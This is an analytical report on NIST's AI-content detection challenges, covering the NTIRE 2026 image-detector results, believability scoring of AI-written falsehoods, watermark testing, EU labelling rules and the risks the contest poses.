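It is unclear whether NIST ever ran the pilot. On its program page, NIST lists a 2026 image challenge as "Coming Soon" and mentions no results from 2025.

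### Image detectors in 2026

A contest at the computer vision conference CVPR gives a better idea of what image detectors can do. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a dataset of 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI images from 42 generators. They distorted half of the test images with one to five edits in a row, such as blur, noise and compression. Of 511 people who registered, 20 teams submitted valid final entries. These are the average AUCs of five of the top nine:

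| Final rank | Team | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Even the winner did worse on distorted images. It wrongly ranked a real image above an AI image in about 0.3% of undistorted pairs and 2.8% of distorted ones. Shallow Real had the third-best AUC on undistorted images but the worst of the nine on distorted ones. In a test without distortions, like the one NIST planned, it would have looked almost as good as the winner.

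The organizers also wanted to test detectors on unfamiliar generators, so they kept images from commercial generators and most of the best open ones out of the training data. But teams could add their own data, and MICV also trained on images from several commercial generators. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how well detectors handle unfamiliar generators. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that detectors have improved substantially but have not yet solved the problem.

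They ranked teams by AUC alone, so the results do not show how many real photographs each detector would wrongly flag at a given cutoff. NIST's BrierN would at least have shown whether detectors gave real photographs low scores.

### Prompters and believability scores

The new text challenge covers more than the pilot's question of who wrote a text. In a plan dated September 16, 2025, NIST (2025) added a third role, the "prompter". For each topic, prompters write two kinds of prompts for the generators. One kind should produce an accurate text, and the other a false or misleading text that the public would still believe.

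Detectors give each text the usual detection score and a believability score, which predicts the share of the public that would believe the text's main message. A believability score of 0.7 predicts that 70% of people would believe it. The score does not measure truth, so an accurate but dull text could score lower than a false one that is well told.

NIST plans to check these predictions by having people rate their own belief in each text from 0 ("I strongly disbelieve it") to 1 ("I strongly believe it"). Turning those ratings into a share of believers requires a cutoff, and NIST did not set one. For example, if everyone rates a text 0.6, everyone believes it with a cutoff of 0.5, and nobody does with a cutoff of 0.8. If 60% of people rate another text 1 and the rest rate it 0, its average rating is also 0.6, but 60% believe it with either cutoff.

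NIST (2026) revised the plan in February, and one of the changes made believability harder to score. In the September version, a good detector's scores had to correlate with the share of people who believed each text. In the revision, a good detector gives lower believability scores to inaccurate or misleading texts. These goals conflict when many people would believe a false text. If 80% of the public would believe it, a detector that predicts 0.8 is right under the September version, but under the revision it does worse than one that predicts 0.2. Detector teams need to know whether NIST wants them to predict what people will believe or what they should believe.

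Another change improved how NIST judged generators. In September, NIST counted an AUC of 0.5 or lower as success, which rewarded text that detectors ranked as more human than human writing. In February, it asked for an AUC close to 0.5 and rejected lower values as "over-deception". This settles the pilot's conflict between imitating human writing and misleading detectors.

The challenge's official web page, NIST's *GenAI*, still has the September version of both rules. NIST wrote there that it would finalize the plan after talking with registrants, so it may still settle the differences.

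### What the new design fixes

The new challenge addresses weaknesses in the pilot, where teams ran their own systems and could resubmit until their scores improved. Generator and detector teams must now submit packaged software, which NIST will run on its own servers. The test data stays hidden, and NIST may never release all of it. Systems will run without internet access, except for generators that need approved commercial models. NIST will also cap submissions, which should stop one company from again supplying more than half of a round's entries.

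The results should also be easier to interpret. Generator teams must name the AI model they built on. NIST will publish team names and run unmodified GPT, Claude and Gemini models itself for comparison. Entrants must add something substantial of their own, such as further training or a system that looks up information.

Another weakness is that NIST still assumes that either a person or an AI wrote the whole text. It also does not say who will write the human texts or how many writers there will be, so a detector might again do well by learning a few people's writing habits.

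The February plan also allows only models from US companies and institutions, for security and compliance reasons, and bans anything derived from non-US models. NIST's text challenge will therefore provide no direct evidence about Chinese language models, which people who want to deceive the public can still use. The NTIRE organizers did include Chinese image generators in their dataset.

Requiring teams to submit packaged software could also reduce participation. Only 13 teams competed in the pilot, when they didn't have to hand over their systems, and a company that sells a detector may not want to share it.

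### Delays

NIST originally planned to start the scored evaluation in April 2026. It has since moved the dates at least twice:

| Step | September 2025 plan | February 2026 plan | Later schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | April 30, 2026 |
| Discussion with registrants | January 21, 2026 | April 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dry run | January 28 to March 25, 2026 | May 25 to June 30, 2026 | September to October 2026 |
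| Scored evaluation | April 22 to June 17, 2026 | July 27 to August 31 and September 28 to October 30, 2026 | No date |

The program page is hard to square with even the latest schedule. NIST lists the text challenge there as ongoing, with a launch in October 2026, but also says that dry-run submissions "will be available soon". The October launch may refer to the dry run. (On this page, NIST writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The likely reason is an order replacing the term, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).)

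### The watermark challenge

NIST also lists an image watermark challenge as ongoing since October 2026, but it has not yet released the evaluation plan. The one-line description mentions the ability to embed a watermark and the ability to detect it.

A similar contest run by JPEG Trust, a project of the committee behind the JPEG image format, gives some idea of what this could involve. Each entrant's software receives an image and a random string of 100 bits (zeros and ones), and has to return the image with the string hidden in it.

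A long string makes false positives very unlikely. Suppose a detector reads 100 bits from an image and reports a watermark if at least 80 match the expected string. In an unmarked image, each bit should match by chance about half the time, so the probability of 80 or more matches is about one in 1.8 billion. An AI-text detector's false positive rate is much harder to estimate.

Watermarks are hard to make durable because a mark strong enough to withstand more cropping and compression is also more likely to be visible. A useful test would measure durability, visibility and the false positive rate. NIST planned no distortions for its image pilot, so whether its watermark test includes them is worth checking.

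### Marking content or analyzing it

Supporters of marking AI-generated content argue that detection should rely on a known signal instead of guesses from traces that keep changing. Voss (2026) makes this case for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*. Google designed the watermark to survive edits that defeat other detectors, and its detector can show which regions of a partly edited image carry the mark. Google opened the detector to users worldwide on October 7, 2026, and it handles more than a million requests a day across Google's services.

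The argument for content analysis is that some media carries no readable mark. Voss notes that SynthID's detector recognizes only media that Google and its partners have marked. If 70% of the AI images in circulation carried a readable mark, even a perfect watermark detector would miss the other 30%. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, and metadata is easily lost.

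When a detector finds a watermark, that is better evidence than content analysis can give, because false positives can be very rare. But the lack of a detected watermark is only weak evidence that a person made the image. For images without one, content analysis is often the only automated option, and its errors matter more because its results are less certain. The NTIRE results also suggest that ordinary editing weakens the traces that content analysis relies on, as it does watermarks.

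### Labeling laws

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems, but an amending law gave providers of systems already on the EU market until December 2. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

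Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that the EU's labelling rules apply both to those who make AI systems and to those who use them to produce content that looks authentic.

Text providers are also adapting, even though text is hard to mark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models. Experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

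Ball objects that a provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) without informing anyone. A person who receives a marked image in a group chat cannot see the mark and may have no way to check for it. Google opened its detector two days after Ball wrote this, which helps with SynthID marks, but people still have to suspect an image and know which detector to use.

These laws make independent watermark tests more useful. Regulators will want to know whether a company's watermarks survive ordinary sharing, and the company's own figures may not be enough to show this. NIST's watermark challenge could provide independent evidence if it tests the systems companies use.

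The US Department of Homeland Security is also testing deepfake detection, but its RIVR-2 benchmarks are narrower, covering software that checks people's identity remotely, for instance by matching a selfie to an ID. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the department plans tougher datasets, recurring tests and named results for the next round. A detector that does well on these benchmarks may still miss a fabricated news photograph.

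### Could the contest help deceivers?

NIST is asking prompters to get AI systems to write convincing falsehoods, and it will score the prompters partly on how believable the results are. It plans to look at the highest believability score as well as the average, so one very persuasive falsehood could help a team stand out. One worry is that a government contest will teach people to deceive.

NIST says in the September plan and on the challenge's web page that the misleading texts can be used to train detectors to recognize others like them. It left this explanation out of the February revision.

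The answer is reasonable, but NIST's rules make it hard to carry out. Its participation rules forbid entrants to share the data it supplies, to keep using that data after a challenge ends, or to train their systems on data that NIST has released publicly. This keeps the misleading texts away from deceivers, but also from the detector teams that have the most use for them. NIST could give the texts to other developers or train detectors itself, but it has announced no plan to do either.

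The rules also cover only what NIST supplies. A team that finds an effective way to prompt a model for falsehoods keeps that knowledge, and NIST allows participants to publish their research.

The detection scores probably add little risk, because anyone can already generate text with a commercial model and run it through a public detector. The believability ratings are more sensitive, because few people can afford to test which of many false texts the public finds most convincing. The same ratings could help defenders decide which falsehoods to answer first. The risk depends largely on whether NIST publishes the winning prompts alongside the ratings, and it has not said whether it will.
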